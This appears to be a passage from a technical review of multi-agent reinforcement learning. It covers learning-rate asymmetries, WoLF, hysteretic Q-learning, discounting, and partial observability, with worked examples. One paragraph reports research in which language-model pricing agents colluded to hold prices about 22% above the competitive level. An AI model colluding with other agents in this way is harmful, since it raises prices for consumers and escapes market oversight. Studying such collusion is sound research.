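Leslie and Collins prove convergence for this game with any number of players, and for all two-player zero-sum and partnership games. They also prove it for Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum and on which many learning rules fail. The proof does not extend to partnership games with three or more players, because the faster players may have several equilibria for a given behavior of the slower ones.

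These games have only one state, but *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves a related result for two-player zero-sum games with many states. After each episode, the agents shift the probabilities of the actions they took according to the total reward, without keeping a value table. To come within an error ε of optimal play, the slow player uses a learning rate proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player uses one proportional to ε^6. For an error of 0.1, the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times higher, ignoring constants.

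The game ends with some probability at every step, and this probability plays the role of 1−γ. The bound on the number of episodes grows as the probability falls, so the guarantee is weaker for games with long horizons. The guarantee also covers only the slow player. A policy picked at random from that player's training history is close to optimal on average, but the player's final policy may not be. Repeating the training with the roles swapped would give a good policy for the other player.

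Daskalakis and colleagues' players must agree in advance which of them will learn slowly. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) does not count asymmetric methods as independent learning. Leslie and Collins avoid this agreement by having each player draw a random exponent ρ between 0.5 and 1 and set its learning rate to λ = n^(−ρ) in round n. Two players almost never draw the same exponent, but they may draw similar ones. With exponents of 0.70 and 0.75, one player's learning rate is still only twice the other's after a million rounds, so convergence in the limit may be a poor guide to a run of realistic length.

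### Slow when winning, fast when losing

An agent can also change its own learning rate. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) call their principle for doing this "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF). Their theory concerns two-action games in which each agent raises the probability of an action in proportion to how much more that action earns than the other action. In Matching Pennies, if two such agents have constant learning rates, their probabilities circle around the point where each agent chooses both actions equally often.

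A WoLF agent compares what its current policy earns with what its equilibrium policy would earn against the same opponent. If the current policy earns more, the agent is winning and uses a low learning rate, ℓ_min. Otherwise it uses a high one, ℓ_max.

Suppose the goalkeeper jumps left 70% of the time and the kicker kicks left 60% of the time. The goalkeeper saves 54% of the kicks, compared with 50% if both chose sides evenly, so it is winning. It slowly moves further left, away from 50%. The kicker scores with 46% of its kicks, so it is losing and moves quickly to the right, toward 50%. Bowling and Veloso prove that in such games an agent is winning exactly when it is moving away from the equilibrium. Each full cycle around the equilibrium therefore brings the pair closer to it, multiplying their distance by (ℓ_min/ℓ_max)². If the high rate is twice the low one, the distance falls to a quarter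 with each cycle.

With infinitely small steps, two WoLF agents reach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. The variable rate matters only if the sole equilibrium is mixed, because otherwise agents of this kind converge at any positive rates. One WoLF agent is enough, since the distance to the equilibrium still halves with every turn around it when the opponent's rate is constant. But in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so the agents converge to that.

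The agent in the theorem has to know the payoffs, the opponent's probabilities and an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso's practical version learns Q-values instead and uses the average of its own past policies in place of the equilibrium. They have no convergence proof for it, but they tested it in a simplified soccer game. After a million steps of self-play, they froze one player's policy and trained a challenger to beat it. WoLF policies did better against their challengers than policies trained only at the high rate or only at the low rate. So the timing of the rate change seems to matter, as well as the average rate.

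### Good surprises and bad surprises

In games where all agents receive the same reward, an agent's bad result is often due to its partner's action rather than its own. *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) therefore uses a learning rate α when the TD error is positive and a smaller rate β when it is negative.

They tested this in the Climbing game, where both agents earn 11 if both choose action a, but lose 30 if one chooses a and the other b. A third action, c, never brings a loss. Suppose an agent values a at 5, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. A reward of 11 would raise the estimate to 5.6. A loss of 30 would instead lower it from 5 to 4.65, whereas an ordinary Q-learner's estimate would drop to 1.5.

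If the partner chooses a with probability p and b otherwise, the estimate Q for action a stops changing, on average, when

αp(11 − Q) = β(1−p)(Q + 30)

At p = 0.5 this gives Q = 7.3. An ordinary learner would reach the true average of −9.5 and switch to c. The hysteretic agent's estimate is too high for its current partner but closer to what the two could earn together, so it keeps choosing a for long enough that the partner can learn to do the same.

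The table shows how often pairs ended on a best joint action in 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds.

| Learner | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning (β = α = 0.1) | 12.1% | 64% |
| Ignores all bad surprises (β = 0) | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic (β = 0.01) | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The Penalty game has two best outcomes, both agents choosing a or both choosing c. If one chooses a and the other c, the penalty is 100. Agents that ignore all bad surprises (β = 0) learn only that a and c have each given the maximum reward, so they choose between the two at random and match half the time. With a small positive β, mismatches lower an agent's estimate of one action more than the other, which breaks the tie.

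Optimism also misleads agents when rewards depend on chance, because they cannot tell bad luck from a partner's mistake. If an action gives a reward of 20 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 2, but a hysteretic agent with these learning rates would value it at about 10.5 and prefer it to a certain reward of 5.

Hysteretic learners also did well in games with several states. Matignon and colleagues found that when two predators chased a prey on a grid, hysteretic learners caught it about as often as a single Q-learner that controlled both predators. Independent Q-learners with a single learning rate did worst. These results come from simulations, without a convergence proof, and they show a better outcome only where the agents share a goal.

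The method does not solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so giving less weight to bad surprises raises the estimated values of both actions without changing which is higher. *Learned Collusion* (2023) studies another kind of leniency, which biases the agent's choices instead of its learning rates. Ordinary Q-learners have more trouble cooperating in games with noisy, private payoffs. A suitable bias can sustain cooperation in these games, and players may have an incentive to adopt it.

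### Does it pay to learn slowly?

A slow learner does not necessarily gain by forcing a fast partner to adapt. The slow agents of Leslie and Collins adjust to the partner's current behavior without anticipating its response, so unequal learning rates do not change the equilibria, though they can change which one the agents reach.

In a game of Chicken, each agent either yields or insists. Each earns 3 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Insisting is better only if the partner yields more than half the time. If both start by yielding 60% of the time, both begin to insist more. The fast learner is the first to yield less than half the time, so the slow learner then does better by yielding, and the fast learner ends up with 4. If both start by yielding 40% of the time, both begin to yield more. The fast learner is the first to yield more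 than half the time, so the slow learner then does better by insisting and ends up with 4.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, a slow learner loses to a fast one. Suppose that in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a fast learner stops cooperating after 10 rounds and a slow one after 1,000. The table gives the row player's total payoff before both defect for good.

| | Partner is fast | Partner is slow |
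|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 40 | 4,990 |
| Slow learner | −950 | 4,000 |

These totals themselves form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by learning fast, but two slow learners earn far more than two fast ones.

In large populations, slow learners can make cooperation permanent. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents that all play repeated donation games with one another. An agent's policy consists of its reciprocity p, the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness q, the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Each agent changes p and q in the direction that most increases its long-run average payoff.

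One more act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and returns (p − q)b, where p and q are the partner's. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff only if the partner's p − q is above c/b. The agents start with random policies, so at first cooperating more lowers their payoffs, and forgiveness collapses throughout the population. The fast learners also lose most of their reciprocity. Slow learners that started with a high p keep more of it, because almost everyone is defecting by the time they adapt, so they would gain little by changing how they respond to cooperation.

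The outcome then depends on how much reciprocity is left. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, enough reciprocity survived to make cooperation worthwhile. The population moved to generous Tit-for-Tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and, at c/b = 1/2, forgives about half of all defections. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached this state, in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with a uniform rate. The populations always recovered when rates varied and never did when they were uniform.

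Once agents reach generous Tit-for-Tat, slow learners earn no more than fast ones, because every policy earns the same against such a partner. Before that, slow learners probably earn less, because they keep cooperating after others have stopped. These agents calculate exact gradients instead of learning from sampled rewards, so TD learners might behave differently. Cooperation can also arise without unequal rates, since small random disturbances had a similar effect in populations with a uniform rate, though not in isolated pairs.

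### Unequal patience

Each agent uses its own discount factor to weigh the gain from defecting against later losses, so each agent must be patient enough individually. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim Trigger requires both agents to have a discount factor (γ) of at least 0.5. A pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 cannot sustain cooperation with this strategy, even though their average is 0.65. If both agents have the same learning rate (α), the less patient agent's value estimates converge about six times as fast when rewards are steady.

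Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested unequal patience directly. They had language models set prices for two competing sellers and used the prompt to tell each model how far ahead to maximise profit. Prices were about 22% above the competitive level when both sellers were patient, about 10% above it when one was patient and the other myopic, and roughly at that level when both were myopic.

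The threshold argument alone implies that the mixed pair won't collude if the myopic seller's discount factor is below the threshold. But prices can rise without collusion. In the demand model that Keppo and colleagues use for their theory, a seller's most profitable price rises with its rival's. So if the patient seller keeps its price high, the myopic one also charges more than the competitive price, even if it cares only about the current round. The experiment supports the prediction that unequal patience weakens cooperation, but the sellers were not TD learners.

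Unequal patience can also determine who gives way. In Barfuss and colleagues' turn-taking game, the agent that gives way in state 1 needs a γ above 0.3125, but the one that gives way in state 2 needs only 0.14. Suppose a patient agent with γ = 0.9 plays a myopic one with γ = 0.2. If exploration is rare, the game has two stable outcomes. In one, they take turns, with the myopic agent giving way in state 2, and each averages 5 per round. In the other, the myopic agent always defects, and the patient one gives way in state 2 to get back to state 1 sooner. The patient agent averages 1.8 and the myopic agent 2.8.

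## Why a short horizon can help an agent that sees only part of the state

A myopic agent can do better than a patient one even when no other agent is learning. Barfuss and Mann found such a case in a navigation task where the agent could not tell some places apart. The task was partially observable, meaning that the agent's observation, the signal it receives, did not fully identify the state.

### The navigation experiment

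The task is adapted from a grid world that Parr and Russell published in 1995. The original grid is four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked, which leaves 11 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the top right square and −1 for entering the square below it. Both end the episode, and the agent restarts on one of the other nine squares at random. All other moves give a reward of 0. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and stays put if it walks into a wall.

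With full observation, the agent recognises every square. With partial observation, it senses only whether there is a wall directly to its east or west. There are six observations in total, two for the final squares and four for the other nine. On the original layout, these four are:

| Walls the agent senses | Squares where it could be |
|---|---|
| None | Two in the top row, two in the bottom row |
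| West only | Both left-hand corners, and the square next to the penalty |
| East only | The bottom right corner |
| East and west | The middle of the left-hand column |

In the top left corner the agent should go east, but next to the penalty the same move costs it 1.

Barfuss and Mann ran their deterministic equations with a learning rate of α = 0.01, from 15 random starting policies per setting. They report exploration as β′, the intensity of choice for unscaled rewards, which avoids the scaling problem described earlier.

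| | γ = 0.99, β′ = 50 | γ = 0.4, β′ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation | Quickly learns the optimal policy | Earns less, and chooses less decisively the farther it is from the goal |
| Partial observation | Earns less | Earns more |

They also tried a grid of other combinations of γ and exploration. With full observation, a high enough γ and little enough exploration always gave the optimal reward. With partial observation, the best results needed a particular combination of more exploration and a lower γ. Even then, the agent earned about a tenth of what it could earn with full observation.

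Barfuss and Mann suggest two reasons why a short horizon can help. An agent that cannot identify its state often needs a random policy, which exploration provides. It may also gain little from anticipating distant rewards when it does not know which state it is in. They did not test either explanation, but small examples can distinguish the two.

### What an observation means depends on behavior

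The equations need the average reward for each action after each observation, but rewards depend on the true state. Barfuss and Mann bridge the gap in four steps:

1. They combine the agent's policy with the probabilities of each observation to find how often it takes each action in each true state.
2. From this they calculate P(s), the share of time the agent spends in each state s.
3. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the state is s when the agent observes o.
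4. They use these probabilities to average the rewards and the next observations, and put the averages into the same update as before.

If O(s, o) is the probability of observing o in state s, the third step is

B(o, s) = O(s, o) P(s) / Σ_s′ O(s′, o) P(s′)

The agent treats each observation as if it were a state and does none of this reasoning. The formula describes what the agent would experience over an infinite batch.

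P(s) depends on the policy, so B(o, s) does too. When the agent changes its behavior, it changes how likely each state is given an observation, and therefore the expected reward for each action. So a single learner with hidden states has a learning target that moves as its own policy changes.

### When the best policy is random

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In one state, action A earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while B earns −R and leaves it where it is. In the other state, A and B are reversed.

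An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and −R in all the remaining rounds. An agent that chooses at random averages 0. Alternating between A and B would earn R in every round except possibly the first, but that requires memory. When an agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here the best memoryless policy is random, and its advantage over deterministic memoryless policies grows without limit as R increases.

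This supports the first explanation, but it cannot explain why a lower γ would help, because both actions lead to the same observation and the future value cancels, as in a game with one state.

Barfuss and Mann simulated a version of this problem with R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01. When the observations carried no information, agents with β′ = 40 learned to choose at random. Agents with β′ = 400 kept switching between almost always going left and almost always going right, and averaged about −1.

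This cycle looks like the overshooting in Matching Pennies and the two-road example. If the agent goes left with probability x, it spends a share x of its time in the left-hand state, so going left earns 1 − 2x on average and going right earns 2x − 1. Close to x = 1/2, each update multiplies the log-odds of going left by

1 − α(1 + β′)

The factor is 0.59 at β′ = 40 and −3.01 at β′ = 400. A learning rate α below 0.005 would raise it above −1 at β′ = 400, so the agent would settle. Barfuss and Mann attribute the cycle to partial observability combined with a high intensity of choice. However, α matters just as much here, and they did not vary it.

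### How merged states corrupt future values

Testing the second explanation requires a problem where the best memoryless policy is not random. Suppose an agent at a fork can pick up a coin worth 1 or walk on. Whichever it does, half the time it next enters a full room, which gives it a reward of 6. The other half of the time, it stays at the fork if it picked up the coin and enters an empty room if it walked on. Both rooms lead back to the fork, and the agent can't tell them apart.

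Picking up the coin is better at every discount factor, because walking on only adds visits to an empty room. But an agent that always picks up the coin has seen only full rooms, so it puts a high value on being in a room. Walking on always leads to a room, while picking up the coin does so only half the time. If the discount factor is high enough, the agent will walk on and leave the coin.

In the infinite-batch equations with little exploration, this happens when γ exceeds 0.5. As the agent walks on more often, it finds more empty rooms and its estimate for a room falls. It settles where both actions look equally good:

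| Discount factor γ | Picks up the coin | Rooms that are full | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 89% | 2.48 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 70% | 2.09 |
| 0.99 | 51% | 67% | 2.01 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent does barely better than random choice, which would average 2. If it could distinguish the rooms, it would average 2.67 at any γ. A short horizon helps because the agent's estimate of the future is wrong, and a low γ gives that estimate less weight. The misleading reward is only one step away, so the problem is not uncertainty about distant rewards.

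Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of error is general. If an agent keeps its behavior fixed while it learns, and tries every action, Q-learning converges even in problems with hidden states. But it treats each observation as a state, so the values it learns are averages over the hidden states that produce that observation. In one of their examples, TD learning gives two places the same value because both lead to the same observation, although only one of them reliably leads to a reward of 2.

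The errors do not always make patience harmful. Barfuss and Mann also studied an agent harvesting a renewable resource, with γ fixed at 0.9. Most ways of merging neighbouring stock levels lowered its reward, but a few raised it by about 1%. In those cases the agent acted as if it were more patient than its discount factor implied.

### The discount factor does not change which policy is best

The patient agent at the fork fails even by its own standard. Suppose one weights the discounted value of each observation, V(o), by P(o), the share of time the agent spends there. Singh and colleagues prove that

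Σ P(o) V(o) = average reward per step / (1−γ)

This holds because, in the long run, the agent's next state has the same distribution as its current state. If V̄ is the weighted value and r̄ is the average reward, then V̄ = r̄ + γV̄.

Raising γ therefore multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and doesn't change how the policies rank. The discount factor affects only which policy the agent learns. At γ = 0.99, the agent learns a policy that scores 201, while always picking up the coin scores 267.

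The agent misses the better policy because it compares actions one observation at a time and treats the meaning of each observation as fixed. Singh and colleagues also show that when states are hidden, there may be no single policy that is best for every observation. They recommend judging policies by average reward instead, which is how Barfuss and Mann measured success in the navigation task.

### Both mechanisms in the grid

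On the original layout of the navigation task, a memoryless policy needs randomness to earn a positive average reward. The agent can enter the goal only by going east from a square with no side walls, so without randomness it must go east whenever it senses no side walls. In the bottom row, this takes it to the right-hand corner. From there it can either step into the penalty or go back west and repeat the loop forever.

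A modest amount of randomness solves this. Suppose that when the agent senses no walls, it goes north or east with equal probability. When it senses a wall to the west, it goes north 80% of the time and east 20%. It goes west from the bottom right corner and north from the middle of the left-hand column. This policy reaches the goal in about 91% of episodes and earns roughly 40% as much per step as the best policy with full observation. Barfuss and Mann's memoryless learners earned only about a tenth, which suggests that much of their shortfall comes from learning rather than from the limits of memoryless policies.

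The experiment cannot fully separate the two mechanisms, because a lower γ also makes behavior more random, and this randomness could account for part of its advantage. For example, an agent with full observation in the corner farthest from the goal wastes one step if it walks into the wall. Assuming it plays well afterwards, at β′ = 20 it makes a useful move only about 1.4 times as often as this mistake when γ = 0.4, but more than 100 times as often when γ = 0.99.

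Still, extra randomness is probably not the whole explanation. Barfuss and Mann varied γ and β′ independently, and the agents that did best were both more myopic and more exploratory. If only randomness mattered, a patient agent with enough exploration might have done equally well. However, a low γ makes the agent's actions more random far from the goal than near it, while exploration spreads randomness differently across the squares. A cleaner test would adjust β′ separately for each square.

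Barfuss and Mann write more generally that learners with partial observation need more exploration and less weight on future rewards. The evidence for putting less weight on future rewards is thin, because they varied γ only in the navigation task and not in the other four, two of which had a pair of agents. They did not vary α in any of the five tasks, so their results don't show whether slower learning would have helped the patient agent in the grid.

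### Short horizons as protection against too little data

Single-agent research provides another argument for short horizons. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study an agent that estimates how its environment works from limited data and then plans with the estimate. The agent can plan with a discount factor γ lower than γ_eval, the discount factor used to judge the result.

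They show that a lower γ leaves fewer policies to choose from. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Choosing among many policies with little data risks overfitting, which means picking one that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

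With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning with γ is at most

(γ_eval − γ) R_max / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R_max / (1−γ)²] √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n)]

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and n is the number of samples of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from overfitting, which rises with γ and shrinks with more data.

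The bound is very loose. With ten states, two actions, rewards of up to 1, γ_eval = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 samples of every action in every state, the bound is lowest near γ = 0.97 if all 1,024 policies count. Even there, it allows a loss of 85 out of a possible 100. The bound is therefore more useful for showing the direction of the effect than for choosing a value of γ.

Experiments showed an effect in the same direction. Across 1,000 random problems of this size, again with γ_eval = 0.99, the best planning discount factor averaged less than 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern, and *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon also lengthens when the agent has accurate prior knowledge.

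However, overfitting cannot explain the navigation result. Barfuss and Mann's equations assume an infinite batch, so the second term of the bound is zero and the first favors the highest γ. Merging states causes an error that more data does not remove. Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer with the earlier finding that a short horizon can also reduce the damage from approximation errors, which fits the navigation result better.

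François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, separate the two kinds of error. If the agent's summary of its past loses an amount of information ε about the hidden state, the loss that remains with unlimited data is at most

2ε R_max / (1−γ)³

This limit is about 216,000 times higher at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.4. That does not prove that a lower γ would help, because the theorem uses the same γ for the agent's learning and for its evaluation.

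In their experiments, agents that remembered the last three observations learned random problems with eight hidden states. A low training discount factor worked better with little data, and a high one worked better with a lot. The result with plentiful data may differ from the navigation task because these agents had more memory and learned from data collected by choosing actions at random. Because the actions were random, the agents' own learning could not change what an observation meant.

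Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, merged the states of 10,000 random ten-state problems into one to eight observations. They looked for the discount factor above which the optimal policy no longer changes. This threshold tended to fall as they merged more states, and it was zero when all states looked the same. The result shows that a long horizon becomes less necessary, but not that it becomes harmful. They treated the merged states behind each observation as equally likely whatever the agent did, which rules out the mechanism in the coin example.

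They also trained deep learners to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. The highest worked best when the sensors were accurate. With moderate sensor noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. With noisy sensors, the agents had both imperfect information and finite data, so the test does not show which of the two made short horizons useful.

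A short horizon is a clear disadvantage when an agent needs several steps to find out what state it is in. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares planners that track the probabilities of hidden states, including one that gives extra weight to gaining information. In two tasks that required several observations, this planner did no better at γ = 0.9 and 0.95 than one that considered only rewards. At γ = 0.99, its success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other. A memoryless agent cannot benefit from a longer horizon in this way, because it forgets each observation when the next one arrives.

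### Using more real rewards before trusting an estimate

An agent can also reduce the influence of bad estimates without lowering γ, by waiting for more real rewards before it uses an estimate for the rest. At the fork, two steps are enough. If the agent waits to see what the room contained before it updates its estimate for walking on, it learns that picking up the coin is better, whatever the value of γ.

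In many algorithms, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much each update relies on real rewards rather than estimated values. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary TD learning, which uses one real reward per update. As λ approaches 1, the update relies almost entirely on real rewards.

In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) measures the effect in a problem with an exact solution. The agent tries to keep a quantity close to zero while a hidden force pushes it. The best memoryless policy has a cost only 10.4% higher than that of the best possible controller. But an actor-critic learner with λ = 0 tends toward a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. Its critic cannot represent the hidden force, so it attributes the force's effects to the quantity it observes.

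With the discount factor fixed at about 0.998 per step, raising λ from 0.98 to 0.99 removes almost all of this excess cost. The right λ depends on how long the hidden force persists, because the learner has to look ahead about two or three times that long. Deep learners also had much lower costs at λ = 0.99 than at 0.9.

So merged states need not hurt a patient learner if it relies less on its own estimates. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports an older finding that fits this: under partial observation, Q-learning often does poorly, while SARSA(λ) often does very well. Barfuss and Mann's learners all used a single real reward in each update. Running the navigation task with a higher λ would show how much of the advantage of γ = 0.4 comes from this choice.

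### One step of memory

Memory addresses the cause of the problem by letting the agent tell merged states apart. In the two-state problem with uninformative observations, an agent that remembered its last action learned to alternate within two updates, even at β′ = 400. It then earned the maximum reward of 1.

Barfuss and Mann gave the navigation agent a memory of either its last action or its previous observation. Either kind of memory halved the gap in reward between this agent and the fully observant one. On the original layout, the previous observation distinguishes two squares that are among the most dangerous to confuse. An agent that has just sensed walls on both sides and now senses a wall only to the west may be in the top left corner, but it cannot be next to the penalty.

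Memory also moved the best settings toward those of the fully observant agent, with higher γ and less exploration than the memoryless agent needed. Agents that remembered their last action did best with a high γ and somewhat more exploration, while those that remembered an observation did best with little exploration across a wider range of γ. Learning took noticeably longer near the settings that gave high rewards, so an experimenter who stops runs early could miss those settings.

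Memory helps most when there is a large gap between the reward an agent can get without it and the reward it could get with perfect memory or full observation. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes choosing test problems by this gap. In Gözel's problem the gap is small, and deep learners that received the last 32 observations did no better than memoryless ones at the same λ. Those observations contained enough information to estimate the hidden force, but the learners did not learn to use it.

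## Partial observation and cooperation between learners

The navigation agent that did better with a short horizon was learning alone. In a social dilemma, an agent may also be unable to observe which game it is playing or what its partner has done. The discount factor it needs to cooperate depends on which of these is hidden.

### Not knowing which game it is

Barfuss and Mann studied two memoryless Q-learners that face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt in each round, with equal chance. Each agent receives a signal that names the wrong game with probability ν, the noise level. At ν = 0 the signal is always right, and at ν = 0.5 it is useless. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments*, list the payoffs, which differ only for a lone defector:

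| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

With perfect signals, the agents learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, from most starting policies, to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. They then average 2.5 per round.

Noise can make it worthwhile to cooperate in both games. If the partner always cooperates, cooperating earns the agent 5 in either game. When the agent's signal indicates a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 6 if the signal is right and 2 if it is wrong. If the signal is wrong with probability ν, defecting earns 6 − 4ν on average. This is less than 5 when ν is above 1/4, so permanent mutual cooperation is stable above that noise level if exploration is rare.

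In the simulations, a little noise lowered the average reward to about 2, because the agents sometimes mistook a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma and defected. At higher noise levels, mutual cooperation in both games became stable. Over a small range of noise levels, Barfuss and Mann found three outcomes, with average rewards of 0, about 2, and 5. Above that range, only the outcomes with rewards of 0 and 5 remained.

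The payoffs explain this pattern. Cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, except when the game is a Stag Hunt and the partner cooperates, in which case it earns 3 more. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

G = 4 × P(Stag Hunt | signal) × P(partner cooperates | Stag Hunt) − 1

Each agent's cooperation raises the other's G, so the two can switch to full cooperation together. At the exploration level used in the simulations (β′ = 50), solving for the equilibria shows that full cooperation is stable above ν ≈ 0.27 and that the policy of following the signal disappears above ν ≈ 0.36. Between these values, both policies exist alongside mutual defection.

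Mutual defection remains stable at every noise level, and noise makes it easier to fall into. With perfect signals, cooperating in the Stag Hunt is the better choice if the partner cooperates there more than 25% of the time. With useless signals, the partner must cooperate more than 50% of the time. In that case, if starting policies are spread evenly, half of all pairs end up defecting in both games, and the average reward over all pairs is 2.5, the same as for informed agents that cooperate in every Stag Hunt. Noise therefore probably helps most at a level just above 0.36, where the partner still needs to cooperate only about 39% of the time.

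### When only one agent is uninformed

The benefit is not mutual if one agent has perfect signals. The informed agent cooperates in every Stag Hunt and defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Above ν = 1/4, the other agent still does best by always cooperating. The informed agent then earns 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in the Stag Hunt, an average of 5.5, while its partner earns −1 and 5, an average of 2. In Barfuss and Mann's simulations, the informed agent likewise exploited the other and averaged more than 5.

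Suppose ν is high enough for cooperation and the agents reach the best outcome available to them. The table shows one agent's average reward.

| | Partner uninformed | Partner informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uninformed | 5 | 2 |
| Agent informed | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The choice to get better signals is thus itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gains 0.5 by getting them, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither has them than if both do. This supports Barfuss and Mann's suggestion that an outside authority may have to control the flow of information, because competing individuals are unlikely to evolve to remain less informed.

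The discount factor has no effect on these results. Either game is equally likely to come next whatever the agents do, and the agents have no memory, so the future value is the same for every action and cancels, as in a game with one state. Barfuss and Mann set γ to 0.5 for this reason. pyCRLD's *Uncertain Social Dilemma*, an example from the research group's software library, uses the same payoffs with actor-critic learners at γ = 0.9. Noise of 0.2 again changes little, and noise of 0.45 has a clear effect. The experiment therefore shows that partial observation can promote cooperation, but it doesn't show that myopia can.

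### Matching Pennies with hidden roles

Barfuss and Mann also added noise to the two-state Matching Pennies game, in which the agents take turns as kicker and goalkeeper. They used γ = 0.9, α = 0.005 and β′ = 200. With perfect observation, the learners cycled or behaved chaotically. At ν = 0.25, learning was still unstable, although rewards seemed to fluctuate less. When the agents could not tell the two roles apart at all, their rewards quickly settled at zero, so neither had an advantage.

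Merging the states stops the agents from chasing each other. Let x be the probability that agent 1 chooses left and y the probability that agent 2 does. Agent 1, which controls when the roles change, keeps goal in a share 1 − x of rounds. The average advantage of left over right is then proportional to

−(2x − 1)(2y − 1) for agent 1, and (2x − 1)² for agent 2

The second expression is never negative, so rewards can only push agent 2 toward left. Once y is above one half, the first expression pushes agent 1 back toward choosing left and right with equal probability. When agent 1 does so, agent 2 loses as goalkeeper whatever it gains as kicker by favoring one side. Only forgetting then moves agent 2 toward equal probabilities, and it works so slowly that the simulated agents had not reached them after 1,000 updates.

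A short horizon would probably not have had the same effect. When learners observe the full state and choose their actions with nearly equal probability, the earlier stability condition for SARSA requires α(1 + β′²/4) to be below 2, but here that quantity is about 50 whatever the discount factor. The future value also cancels when states are merged.

### Not knowing what the partner did before

Patience does matter when the hidden information concerns past behavior. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues study a population in which random pairs play a donation game. Each agent has a good or bad reputation, and its partner sees that reputation with probability q. Under a rule called image scoring, cooperating makes an agent's reputation good and defecting makes it bad. Agents called discriminators cooperate unless they see that their partner's reputation is bad.

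An agent that defects against a good partner saves c now. In the next round, its new partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. The agent can restore its reputation by cooperating in that round, so the damage lasts for one round only. This gives the condition mentioned earlier:

γq > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance q that the partner sees the reputation | γ must exceed |
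|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 or below | no discount factor suffices |

In this setting, learners with poorer information must be more patient to sustain cooperation. A defector is less likely to be punished, so it must care more about the future for the threat of punishment to deter it.

The derivation assumes no exploration and requires agents to defect against partners they know to be bad. The second assumption matters because image scoring gives an agent a good reputation for cooperating with anyone, so cooperating with a bad partner has the same advantage, γqb − c, as cooperating with a good one. Agents free to choose would therefore cooperate with bad partners whenever they cooperate with good ones, which is the same problem that makes Tit-for-Tat unstable.

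More elaborate rules avoid it by treating defection against a bad partner as justified. Geng and colleagues examine eight such rules, known as the leading eight, and find that cooperation is stable under all of them if γ > c/b and agents always see reputations. They do not derive a formula for lower values of q.

In their simulation of image scoring at q = 0.9, 100 agents that began by always defecting learned to discriminate. All their simulations used a discount factor γ of 0.999, which is too far above the threshold to test it.

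### Noisy evidence and price wars

Economists have long studied a similar problem, which they call imperfect monitoring. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) builds on Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model. Firms choose how much to produce and then see the market price, but not each other's output. Because demand is random, a low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that customers wanted less.

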